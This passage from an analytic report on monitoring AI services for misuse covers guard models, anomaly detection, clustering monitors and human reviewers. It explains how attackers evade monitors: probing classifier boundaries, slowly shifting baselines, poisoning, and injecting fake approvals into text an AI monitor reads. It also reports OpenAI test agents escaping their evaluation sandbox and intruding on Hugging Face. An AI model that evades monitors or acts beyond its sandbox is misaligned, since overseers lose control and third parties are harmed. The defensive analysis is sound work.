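The pattern was less regular with Gemma 2. At 27 billion parameters, the guard model caught 32.9% of unseen failures, and adding both anomaly scores raised this only to 33.3%. Adding just the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 35.9%, still below the 38.1% of the 9-billion-parameter version. Feng and colleagues suspect that they trained the largest Gemma model poorly, because they used the same training settings for every size. They may be right, but three sizes in each family are too few to assume that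 the gains will continue in much larger models.

### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false-positive rate applies to harmless conversations like those in training. To test unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which hardly appeared in the training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

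Suppose 1% of the million daily conversations are harmless and in Swahili. The guard model with Mahalanobis distance would flag about 9,840 of these 10,000, roughly doubling the total number of false alarms. If an alarm blocked the answer, the service would be nearly unusable for people writing in Swahili.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data they used to calculate the Mahalanobis distance. The false-positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall, including on familiar failures, stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging because an operator can usually find 20 examples of a popular harmless activity. But somebody first has to recognise what the flagged conversations have in common and check that they are harmless, then do the same for the next unfamiliar language or product feature. The 7.6% rate is also still many times the rate on familiar conversations.

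### Sophos: anomalies as training data

The security company Sophos has used harmless anomalies to improve a supervised classifier of command lines, the text instructions that people and programs give to a computer (Gelman and Bergeron, 2025, *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*). Developers of such classifiers usually collect harmless examples from common, simple commands. A complicated but legitimate command from a system administrator may be unlike any of these, so the classifier mistakes it for an attack.

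Gelman and Bergeron looked for such commands in January 2025 in Sophos's records, which contained about 50 million different command lines a day. They converted each command line into numbers, such as how random its characters looked and how common its words were, and ran three anomaly detectors on the results: an isolation forest, one that measured the distance to the nearest cluster centre, and one that measured reconstruction error. They also tried a version that needed less computation, which used a daily sample of 4 million command lines and numerical representations from a language model trained on code.

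Many anomalies differed only in a file name or a setting, so the researchers removed near-duplicates. They then used OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model, to label the rest as harmless or malicious, and added the harmless ones to the classifier's training data.

They tried this with two existing training sets. One took its labels from fixed text-matching rules. The other also drew on customer incidents and on tests that run suspicious programs in isolation. They tested the classifiers on the three weeks after the training period and on a harder set of expert-labelled cases, which came partly from investigations of real incidents. The AUROCs were:

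| Training data | Following three weeks | Expert-labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 0.999 | 0.707 |
| Rules + harmless anomalies | 0.999 | 0.769 |
| Rules and other sources | 0.998 | 0.614 |
| Rules and other sources + harmless anomalies | 0.999 | 0.894 |

The method needed little human labelling, yet it raised one classifier's score from 0.614 to 0.894, the largest improvement. The version that used fewer resources raised the same classifier's score to 0.806 but barely helped the classifier trained on rules alone.

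The table also shows that a test on later data can be misleading. The same classifier scored 0.998 on data from the following three weeks but only 0.614 on the expert-labelled cases. Commands probably changed little in three weeks, so most of the later data resembled the training data.

Gelman and Bergeron report that o3-mini was almost always right when it labelled a command harmless, based on analysts' checks of a week of anomalies. The researchers don't report how many of the anomalies were malicious commands or how many of those o3-mini caught. If malicious commands were rare, a program that labelled everything harmless would be right about as often. Even a few mistakes would matter, because each would train the classifier to treat a real attack as harmless.

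The pipeline is good evidence that anomaly detection can reduce a classifier's errors on harmless but unfamiliar inputs. That should indirectly help it catch novel threats, since fewer false alarms let an operator lower the threshold. But Gelman and Bergeron didn't report false-positive rates at a fixed threshold or leave any kind of attack out of training.

### Hugging Face: connecting weak signals

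In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a combination of methods exposed the intrusion. The company's anomaly-detection system collects signals from its security records, and a language model sorts them to separate real problems from everyday noise. The company says the correlation between these signals revealed the break-in.

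Correlation can help a lot when each signal is weak. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, and each of three signals is 20 times as likely for an intruder's account as for an ordinary one. An account with one signal has about a 0.2% chance of belonging to an intruder. If the signals are independent, an account with all three has odds of

20 × 20 × 20 × (1 / 9,999) ≈ 0.8

or a probability of about 44%. If a single software update can set off all three signals, they count as little more than one, and the probability stays close to 0.2%. Part of the language model's job is to recognise when signals have such an ordinary explanation.

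Hugging Face also used language models to investigate the intrusion. Analysis agents went through a log of more than 17,000 actions, reconstructed the order of events and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety systems blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. A monitor that blocks attackers can also block investigators, because both work with the same material.

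### How long detection took

The intruders turned out to be agents that OpenAI was testing. OpenAI's technical report on the incident explains that they were trying to solve tasks in an internal cybersecurity evaluation and had escaped the isolated environment that was supposed to contain them. Together, the two companies' reports give this sequence for 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alarm at OpenAI leads staff to unexpected activity in the evaluation. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop. |
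| 5 July | Another alarm leads staff to discover that agents have taken control of an internal system. OpenAI makes repairs and resumes cyber evaluations on 7 July. |
| 11 July | The agents first run commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July | The agents' activity at Hugging Face ends. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | An alarm at OpenAI reveals other unexpected activity on its own systems. |
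| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. |

Hugging Face's disclosure, published on a Thursday, dates the detection only to "earlier this week". If that means Monday 13 July or later, the company noticed the intrusion two to five days after the agents first ran commands on its servers.

According to a later timeline from Hugging Face, quoted by skybrian (2026) in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside its infrastructure for about two and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises that timeline and reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but nothing raised their severity or connected them at the time. This makes the case a less impressive success for combined monitoring, because the system exposed the intrusion but apparently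 too late to prevent most of it. The agents had moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI took longer. Its alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face, and OpenAI took another day to connect the alarm to the intrusion. By then Hugging Face had published its disclosure. The alarm concerned activity on OpenAI's own systems that played no part in the intrusion, so OpenAI might have taken even longer if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

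OpenAI's tools had raised alarms about agents in the same evaluation two weeks before the intrusion, but staff didn't recognise how serious the problem was. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several of them.

There is no independent estimate of the delay. METR (2026) and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour and found that roughly 1,200 agents were involved in the unauthorised communication. Their investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response.

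OpenAI also reports that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. That is hard to verify from outside, and the company had switched off many of those safeguards to measure what the models could do.

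## How adversaries weaken each kind of monitor

Most of the recall figures so far come from threats recorded before the test began. A real attacker can change a blocked request and try again, so recall on recorded threats usually overstates recall against someone who adapts.

Even retrying without learning anything helps the attacker. If a monitor has 90% recall and each attempt has an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

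1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who sends the same request ten times may fail every time, while someone who learns from each failure should do better than 65%. Pramod and colleagues warn that a good score on their own benchmark suggests a monitor will catch unintentional policy violations, but is no evidence about a deliberate adversary.

### Adaptive evaluation

In an adaptive evaluation, testers design attacks against a specific monitor and revise the attacks that fail. They often know exactly how the monitor works, so that the result doesn't depend on keeping the design secret.

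The case for such tests comes largely from image classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), report AI 100-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how defences have repeatedly done well against weak attacks and failed against stronger ones. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another defeated 13 published defences.

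The result of an adaptive evaluation means little unless it is reported with the testers' time, skill and access, which is why Cunningham and colleagues reported their paid testers' hours and queries. Vassilev and colleagues warn that even expert testers can miss weaknesses that attackers with more time, money or luck would find. Testers also usually pursue goals set by the monitor's builders, so an adaptive evaluation mostly measures recall on variants of known threats.

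### The NIST taxonomy applied to monitors

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on machine-learning systems by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong results, such as a low score for a threat. An attack on availability makes the system unusable, for example by causing so many false alarms that staff switch the monitor off. An attack on privacy extracts information about the model or its training data, and the attacker could use this information in either of the other two kinds of attack.

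An attacker who can alter training data can poison a monitor before it runs, while one who controls only their own inputs has to evade it in use. Attackers' knowledge of the system ranges from white-box, where they know everything about it, to black-box, where they can only send inputs and watch what happens.

| Monitor | Main weakness | What the attacker needs | What the operator can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
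| Supervised classifier | Attackers can search for its boundary | Repeated attempts with feedback, or a similar model to practise on | Scores, reasons for refusals, unlimited attempts |
| Anomaly detector | Attackers can imitate normal activity or gradually shift the baseline | Knowledge of normal activity, or a place in the data used for refitting | The choice of measurements and thresholds, control over refitting |
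| Clustering | A campaign can be too small or varied to form a group | Many accounts, or patience | Group sizes and settings, cheap new accounts |
| AI monitor | The text it reads can address it | Control over some of that text | The monitor's instructions, text it doesn't need |

### Searching for a classifier's boundary

In the earlier data-theft example, a thief who copied 3 gigabytes an hour got a logit of 2. If the thief slows to 1.5 gigabytes an hour, the logit falls to −1, and a monitor with its threshold at 0 raises no alarm. Even so, the classifier has made the theft take twice as long.

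An attacker needs feedback to find such a boundary. Vassilev and colleagues report that black-box attackers can typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries, and that some methods need to see only its final classification. Much of this research is on images, so the number may not apply to conversations.

An operator can hide a monitor's scores and explanations, but a refusal still reveals that the monitor flagged the attempt. A monitor that silently alerts staff gives the attacker less to learn from but lets the harmful reply through. The operator therefore has to choose between stopping an attempt and concealing that the monitor detected it.

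Secrecy also gives limited protection because attacks developed on one model often work on others. According to NIST's report, researchers got past a commercial e-mail filter by using what they learned from a substitute model they had trained.

Real attackers may not need sophisticated methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had classified with low confidence, researchers found 100 that someone had altered to evade it, mostly with simple image edits such as cropping or blurring. The sample left out pages that the detector had passed with high confidence, so it can't show how often more sophisticated attacks succeed.

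### Are anomaly detectors harder to evade?

An anomaly detector doesn't need examples of threats, which can make it harder to evade than a supervised classifier. An attacker may get past a supervised classifier by disguising an attack so that it no longer resembles earlier ones, but that doesn't make the attack look normal. An outsider who has just broken into a network may not know what normal activity looks like there.

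An attacker who knows what normal activity looks like can imitate it, and Sommer and Paxson listed evasion among five reasons why anomaly detection is hard. If ordinary accounts keep a processor 5% to 20% busy, a cryptocurrency miner who stays at 20% raises no alarm. The miner gets only about a fifth of the computing power available at 98%, so the detector limits the damage even though it misses the miner. It doesn't limit the damage from an employee who leaks files that they open every day for work.

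Some threats look normal even when the attacker does little to imitate normal inputs. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compared the activations that different prompts produced in the language model Llama-3-8B. Jailbreaks mostly lay near questions that safety-trained models refuse, while the innocent-looking pieces of decomposition attacks mostly lay near questions that models answer. This evidence is rough because it comes from a two-dimensional picture of a much larger space, but it suggests that an anomaly detector using the same activations would rate the pieces as close to normal.

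A detector that needs no threat examples is easier to build for unknown threats, but not necessarily harder to evade. How hard it is to evade depends on how well the attacker knows normal activity and how much of the attack's value they lose by imitating it. Insiders have an advantage because they know normal activity better and lose less by imitating it.

### Shifting the baseline

Detectors that regularly refit their model of normal activity are also vulnerable to poisoning attacks, in which an adversary deliberately gets malicious activity into the training data so that similar activity later looks normal. The mining records in the earlier example had this effect by accident. An adversary can add the activity slowly enough that no single day raises an alarm.

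Suppose a detector compares each account with its own history and updates the average every day:

new average = old average + (today's activity − old average) / 30

Suppose an anomaly detector raises an alarm when an account's activity is more than 3 standard deviations above its average, and the average moves 1/30 of the way toward the account's current activity each day. For simplicity, the standard deviation stays at 1. An account that is always 2.5 above its current average raises that average by 2.5/30, or about 0.083, a day. After 90 days the average has risen by 7.5, so the account can be 10 standard deviations above its original average without an alarm. A sudden jump to the same level would have raised one immediately.

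A second comparison, against a fixed baseline, would catch this account within about a week, as soon as its activity exceeded 3. However, it would also flag people whose work has gradually grown for innocent reasons.

Another defence is to pool accounts into a shared baseline. If the suspect account supplies 3% of the records behind the shared average and every other account stays at 0, the other records keep pulling the average back, and it never rises above about 0.08. But a shared baseline is worse than a separate one for each account at detecting when someone departs from their own usual behaviour.

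In a NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues describe the same problem in industrial control systems. Operators often retrain detectors on recent sensor readings because equipment changes with age, so an attacker could feed in false readings that make a later attack look normal. Researchers have also poisoned anomaly detectors for network traffic and systems that cluster malware. The report gives no success rates for these attacks, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often attackers could exploit it.

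The usual defence is to clean the data before refitting, for example by training several models on different parts of it and discarding records that most of them flag as abnormal. A slow shift is hard to remove this way because each record looks almost normal.

Poisoning can also target availability. In an early attack on a spam filter, researchers sent spam filled with words from legitimate e-mail. The filter correctly learned that these messages were spam and then began to block legitimate e-mail that used the same words.

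### Starving a clustering system

A campaign can escape clustering by being small, slow or varied, but this requires many accounts or a long time, either of which reduces what the attacker gains. Operators can make new accounts harder to obtain by verifying identities, and can keep the clustering settings secret, as Anthropic does with Clio.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts as they arrive. In an adaptive evaluation, six testers who knew the monitor's design attacked successive versions over two months, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. They found that differently worded parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms.

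The team changed the monitor to examine several related clusters for each request and keep only the most suspicious distinct examples. Testing during development is useful because it leads to fixes like this, but it doesn't measure how well the finished monitor resists a new group of testers.

### Text that addresses an AI monitor

A language model receives its instructions and the material it judges as text in the same input. Vassilev and colleagues trace prompt injection to this design, and a language model used as a monitor has the same weakness. Anyone who controls part of the material can include text meant to influence the verdict, such as a false statement that someone has already approved the activity.

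The testers tried this in 644 sessions on the 2026 monitor, which uses a language model to review suspicious clusters. Across several versions, the monitor caught 528 of those sessions, or 82%. That is better than one might expect given how much the testers knew, but the monitor still missed nearly one session in five.

An operator can keep the monitor's instructions secret and remove text the monitor doesn't need, but not the text it has to judge. It may help to ask the monitor about an agent's actions, because an attacker can invent an approval more easily than hide a transfer of files. In a test by Pramod and colleagues on prompt injections, a monitor that judged the purpose of all the messages together had an AUROC of 0.52, about the same as guessing. The same language model scored 0.985 when asked about the agent's latest action.

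The comparison favours the second question because the harmless cases contained the same injected instruction and differed only in that the agent ignored it. A monitor therefore got no credit for flagging the instruction itself. The instructions were also aimed at the agent, not the monitor.

### Scoring sessions and accounts instead of single events

The main defence against decomposition attacks is to give the monitor more context. Pramod and colleagues found that, at a false-positive rate of up to 10%, a monitor that read only an agent's latest message caught 78% of decomposition attacks, while one that read the whole conversation so far caught 94%.

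The first alarm came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the attack in 33% of cases for the first monitor and 43% for the second. Most of the other alarms came before that step. Early alarms aren't always mistakes, since 20 of the 21 examined came after something harmful had appeared in the conversation. But monitors of this kind also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. An operator might want to investigate those users, but has less reason to interrupt a conversation that has already ended safely.

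A session-level monitor misses a task that someone spreads over many sessions. *Magnet* (2026) identifies this as the central failure of current misuse detection and proposes tracking what a user has become able to produce, regardless of their apparent intentions. It also reports that noisy content can hide the relevant signal when a system compresses a user's history too simply.

Brown and colleagues (2025) kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, out of as many as 400, and had a language model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B, this raised the AUROC from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With a smaller guard model, the AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious requests worked better than keeping the most recent, where later harmless requests can push out harmful ones. But precision fell when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's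 activity. The operator must also be able to tell which requests come from the same person.

The 2026 monitor avoids that assumption by comparing requests across accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores each request between 0 and 1, and the system places the request in a cluster with similar ones. A language model reviews the cluster if the new request is suspicious enough or if the sum of the cluster's highest scores exceeds a threshold. For example, five requests that each score 0.45 add up to 2.25, which could trigger a review if the threshold is 2, even though none would raise an alarm alone.

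Brown and colleagues tested it on simulated cyberattacks spread across accounts and mixed with harmless conversations. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it:

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81% to 87% | 2.4% to 3.1% |
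| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

To catch 85% of attacks at the 100-to-1 ratio, the new monitor flagged 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary one. The new monitor added almost no delay for about 99% of requests, because the language model seldom reviewed a cluster.

These gains are real, but a false alarm rate of 1.5% would still mean about 15,000 false alarms a day on the service with a million conversations. That service also has about 10,000 harmless conversations per threat, and the researchers report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The attacks in the table followed the same team's design, so the recall figures don't measure performance against attackers who adapt to the monitor.

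### Limiting repeated attempts

An attacker searching for a weakness leaves a record of failed attempts. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for near-duplicates of requests the model has already refused. A 2026 study by Brown and colleagues supports this approach. Their monitor flagged jailbreaks more often as related activity accumulated across sessions, because the testers reused variants of the same attack even when they switched accounts.

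Operators can also limit the number of queries or close accounts after repeated alarms. Vassilev and colleagues note that such restrictions can interfere with legitimate use. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate is 0.05% per conversation, a harmless user with 1,000 conversations has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Closing accounts at the first alarm would drive away many of the service's best customers. If the operator waits for three alarms, only about 1.4% of such users lose their accounts.

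Attackers also benefit when a defender waits for several alarms before acting. With 90% recall, an attacker has a 10% chance of succeeding before the first alarm and a 27% chance before the third. For a novel threat with 40% recall, the chance before the third alarm is 94%. Limits on repeated attempts therefore work best against threats that the monitor already detects fairly well, and only if attackers can't easily get new accounts.

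### Monitors that fail differently

A second monitor increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing one monitor, the attacker needs ten attempts on average. Adding a second such monitor raises the average to 100 if the monitors' misses are independent, but only to 20 if half of the attempts that pass one monitor also pass the other.

Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate classifiers give complementary signals, but they measured this on recorded jailbreaks. An adaptive attacker looks for inputs that pass both monitors, so combining them may help less in deployment. Monitors that depend on different evidence should be harder to evade together. For example, text that persuades an AI monitor doesn't affect a detector that tracks how many gigabytes an account has copied.

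### Retraining after discovery

Once an operator discovers an attack, it can retrain the monitor on examples. In their 2025 study, Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, on a fifth of their attack prompts and a fifth of the matching harmless ones:

| Attack | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Pieces of decomposition attacks | 0.60 | 0.76 |

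Retraining helped with both, but the pieces remained much harder to recognise. The conditions also favoured the defender, because the same language model wrote the training and test attacks and didn't change its approach after the retraining. A real attacker can start searching again as soon as the retrained version is running.

Retraining can let poisoned data in. For example, attackers can submit their own files to the malware-scanning services that supply training data. NIST's report describes one defence, which is to leave out any new example that makes the classifier less accurate on data the builders already trust. This protects performance on familiar activity, but it can't show whether the new examples have created a blind spot for a threat that isn't in the trusted data.

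## What human reviewers add and where they fail

An operator can retrain a monitor on a new attack only after someone, usually a reviewer who started with one alarm, has worked out what the attack is. Reviewers decide whether an alarm is real, recognise that several alarms belong to a new kind of threat, name it, write the rule or labels that let a monitor find it again, and authorise action against whoever is responsible. Most studies of reviewers measure only how well they decide whether an alarm is real.

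### From first alarm to retrained classifier

One night, at the company whose classifier was trained to detect only data theft and password guessing, the anomaly detector raises an alarm because an account in the sales department has kept a processor 98% busy for six hours. The reviewer finds no record of newly installed software and learns from the account's owner that they were asleep at the time, so the alarm is probably real.

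This check depends on other people's record-keeping. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people from seven security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's network and check its alarms. One analyst said the team had wasted time on a large amount of unfamiliar traffic that came from a new security tool nobody had told them about.

Four more accounts trigger the same alarm that week. Each could be a program stuck in a loop, so five reviewers who each handle one alarm may close all five as faults. A reviewer who sees the alarms together notices that all five accounts contact the same outside server. Nothing has been stolen or damaged, so the case fits neither of the company's categories.

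The reviewer now has to name the threat, and the name determines what the monitor learns. "Cryptocurrency mining" is precise but excludes an intruder who uses the servers to crack passwords. "Unauthorised use of computing" covers both, but the reviewer then has to explain how it differs from an engineer's overnight simulation.

The quickest rule blocks the outside server. It works until the intruder changes the address, and an analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues called rules based on network addresses unreliable for this reason. A retrained classifier should last longer but takes more work. The builders have to add processor load to its inputs, label the five accounts' records as threats, and include harmless records with a high load, such as backups and simulations. They also have to search the old training data for earlier mining, which would be labelled harmless. Finally, they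 use harmless activity to reset the threshold. Five accounts are few examples, although the earlier experiment on retraining guard models started from only one per attack.

Human reviewers often lack the authority to decide whether to suspend an account. An analyst at a centre that monitors other companies' networks told Alahmadi and colleagues that their team could notify customers but had no authority to shut down communications.

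Tamkin and colleagues report a similar process in Anthropic's work on the 2024 US elections. When staff found a worrying group of conversations, they often ran Clio again on a narrower question, read a limited number of conversations and removed accounts if the evidence justified it.

### Right answers without reasons

A reviewer has to know why an alarm was real or false to write a rule. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* with 12 full-time analysts at a European security centre. The analysts had 30 minutes to judge six cases from their centre's records, using their normal tools, and to explain each verdict in writing.

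The 12 analysts judged 60 of the 72 cases correctly. By the researchers' count, they explained 22 of those 60 correctly, although the case-by-case results add up to 23. All 12 correctly judged a routine scan by the company's own security software, and eight could say what it was. Eleven correctly judged harmless traffic from software developers, but only one explained why it was harmless. Some analysts confirmed that they had relied on what felt normal.

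The time limit of about five minutes a case probably made the explanations worse, and the researchers had to use judgement in grading them. Guessing would also have given the right verdict in about half of the 72 cases. But the gap is large and matters most for the later jobs. An analyst who closes an alarm because it feels normal records the label "harmless" but no reason that a colleague could turn into a rule.

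The analysts who explained most cases well had different backgrounds, but they all compared several fields in the logs and checked the database of company machines. Other analysts complained of missing information, nearly all of which was in the logs or that database. Experience and confidence poorly predicted who would explain a case well.

### A threshold is a staffing decision

On the service with a million conversations a day, a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.05% raises about 590 alarms. If each takes ten minutes to check, that comes to

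590 × 10 / 60 ≈ 98 hours a day

or 13 reviewers working eight-hour days. Other false-positive rates from the same example give these workloads:

| Situation | Alarms a day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate of 0.05% | 590 | 98 | 13 |
| The same monitor after a tenth of traffic moves to a new harmless use | 2,540 | 423 | 53 |
| False-positive rate of 0.38% | 3,890 | 648 | 81 |
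| False-positive rate of 1% | 10,100 | 1,680 | 210 |

The 13 reviewers are those on duty each day. If each reviewer works five days a week, a service that runs all seven days has to employ about 18, plus more to cover holidays.

Ten minutes is a reasonable guess for how long an analyst takes to close a routine alarm. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) recorded how long analysts at a university's security centre took to close alarms with the help of an AI assistant. The three who used it most had median times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions. One of them estimated that a usual case takes about 15 minutes by hand and a novel one up to an hour. The alarms that matter most for detecting novel threats may therefore take several times as long as the average.

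Now suppose the operator lowers the threshold, which raises recall from 90% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.2%. The monitor catches five more threats a day and raises about 1,500 more false alarms. Checking them takes 250 hours a day, which requires 31 more reviewers. Each threat caught at the old threshold took about an hour of review, while each of the five extra ones takes 50. That much review could be justified for threats that might kill people, but hardly for spam.

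If the budget is fixed, the reviewers' capacity limits recall whatever the monitor does. Six reviewers can check 288 alarms a day. If 590 arrive and the team checks them in random order, it will reach only about 44 of the 90 real ones. Checking the highest scores first helps with familiar threats, but novel ones tend to score low and would be left until last. OpenAI's internal monitor raises six or seven moderate alarms a day, so its reviewers have a far easier task than those in these examples.

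### What analysts mean by a false positive

Long runs of false alarms may also change how people treat real ones. Alahmadi and colleagues cite the 2013 theft of card data from the American retailer Target. Target's new detection software detected the malware, and staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that scepticism about alarms was one reason nobody acted, which is plausible but not established.

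In a survey before the interviews, 14 of 20 security workers agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts from intrusion detectors overwhelming. The 99% in the paper's title is less well supported, because it is one interviewee's estimate for one centre, and survey answers ranged from one real threat in 100 alerts to one in four.

Several interviewees objected to the term "false positive". They distinguished a mistaken alarm from a "benign trigger", where the rule works as written but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold "drop tables", which the analyst took to be fold-down tables, and every sale raised an alarm because the words "drop table" also appear in a common database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because they would then miss real attacks containing those words.

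Both kinds count as false alarms in calculations of precision, but they need different remedies. Better engineering can fix a careless rule, while recognising a benign trigger requires knowledge of the organisation, which reviewers gain slowly and outside monitoring firms may never get. Those firms also have a reason to pass on too many alarms. An engineer at one of them said that most analysts were afraid not to report an alarm to the customer.

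The interviews are good evidence about how the work feels and how analysts reason, but they don't measure whether someone who has dismissed 500 alarms is more likely to dismiss the next real one. The researchers recruited participants through managers. An earlier study by Kokulu and colleagues reported that security staff didn't regard false positives as a serious problem. The centres in both studies mostly checked network alarms, so reviewers who read people's conversations with an AI model could react differently.

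### People miss what they rarely see

In visual search experiments, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for a target in simulated baggage images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

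The prevalence a reviewer sees is the monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. In the running example, about 15% of alarms are real at a false-positive rate of 0.05%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, only 0.9% are real, which is close to the prevalence at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of targets. Reviewers who missed 30% would confirm 63 of the 90 threats the monitor caught. If a stricter monitor caught only 80 threats but its reviewers missed 15%, they would confirm 68. Lowering the alarm threshold can therefore reduce the number of threats an operator finds, even with unlimited staff.

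The 30% miss rate in that calculation comes from baggage screening, which differs from reviewing alarms. Baggage screeners search an image for a target that may be anywhere in it, usually within seconds. Alarm reviewers start from something a monitor has already flagged, and they can look up more records. But the tasks are also similar. An alarm stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it, and *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that screening images do too, unlike the fleeting signals in older research on vigilance. The misses may also have the same cause. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most of the misses to drifting attention, which is not specific to searching images. Alarm reviewers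 probably miss threats for this reason too, but 30% is only a rough guide to how many.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, which also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images gave no better detection than having two people screen.

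A security team could try the same with planted threats, but practice on known kinds of threat might do little to help reviewers notice new ones.

### AI assistance that is usually right

Since reviewers are slow and their attention drifts, many operators now give them an AI assistant that gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. This creates a risk of automation bias, or relying too much on an automatic system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes between errors where people follow wrong advice and errors where they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. A missed novel threat is an error of the second type.

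The strength of the bias depends on the people and the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence was much weaker when experts did realistic work than when paid volunteers did tasks in which they had no stake. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 estimates of the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice reversed a correct judgement 38 times, about 7% of the estimates, and right advice corrected a mistaken one 29 times. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

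The most relevant experiment is in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, where Bono (2025) randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without Microsoft's phishing triage assistant. Each analyst judged 25 real e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported, five of them malicious. The assistant had made no mistakes on the original collection, so Bono planted some by reversing its verdict on two e-mails per analyst and attaching a plausible justification. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that the assistant was right about 80% of the time when it called an e-mail malicious and 95% when it called one harmless.

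| The e-mail | The assistant's verdict | Analysts correct without assistant | Analysts correct with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 52% | 46% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 83% | 54% |

The assistant helped analysts clear harmless e-mails, which unaided analysts did badly. But analysts missed 46% of the malicious e-mails that the assistant wrongly called harmless, compared with 17% without help. The differences in the first and third rows were too small to rule out chance. Analysts therefore questioned the assistant's alarms about as much as they would have anyway, but became less careful when it called an e-mail harmless.

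Bono concludes that operators should let the assistant close the e-mails it considers harmless, because people who check them mostly agree with it. On the original collection, analysts using the assistant found 6.5 times as many malicious e-mails per minute, and 83% of that improvement came from not having to read the e-mails it considered harmless.

His figures also support a different conclusion. If the assistant catches 80% of malicious e-mails and analysts confirm 88% of those, the operator finds about 70% of them. If analysts also check the e-mails that the assistant cleared, they find 54% of the malicious ones it missed, and the total rises to 81%, about the same as analysts working alone. For ordinary phishing, the extra 11 percentage points may not justify reading so much harmless mail. For a new kind of threat that the assistant mostly clears, those biased reviewers would be nearly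 the only defence. The planted errors also differed from a real blind spot, because they reversed verdicts that the assistant had got right.

### Speed, accuracy and local knowledge

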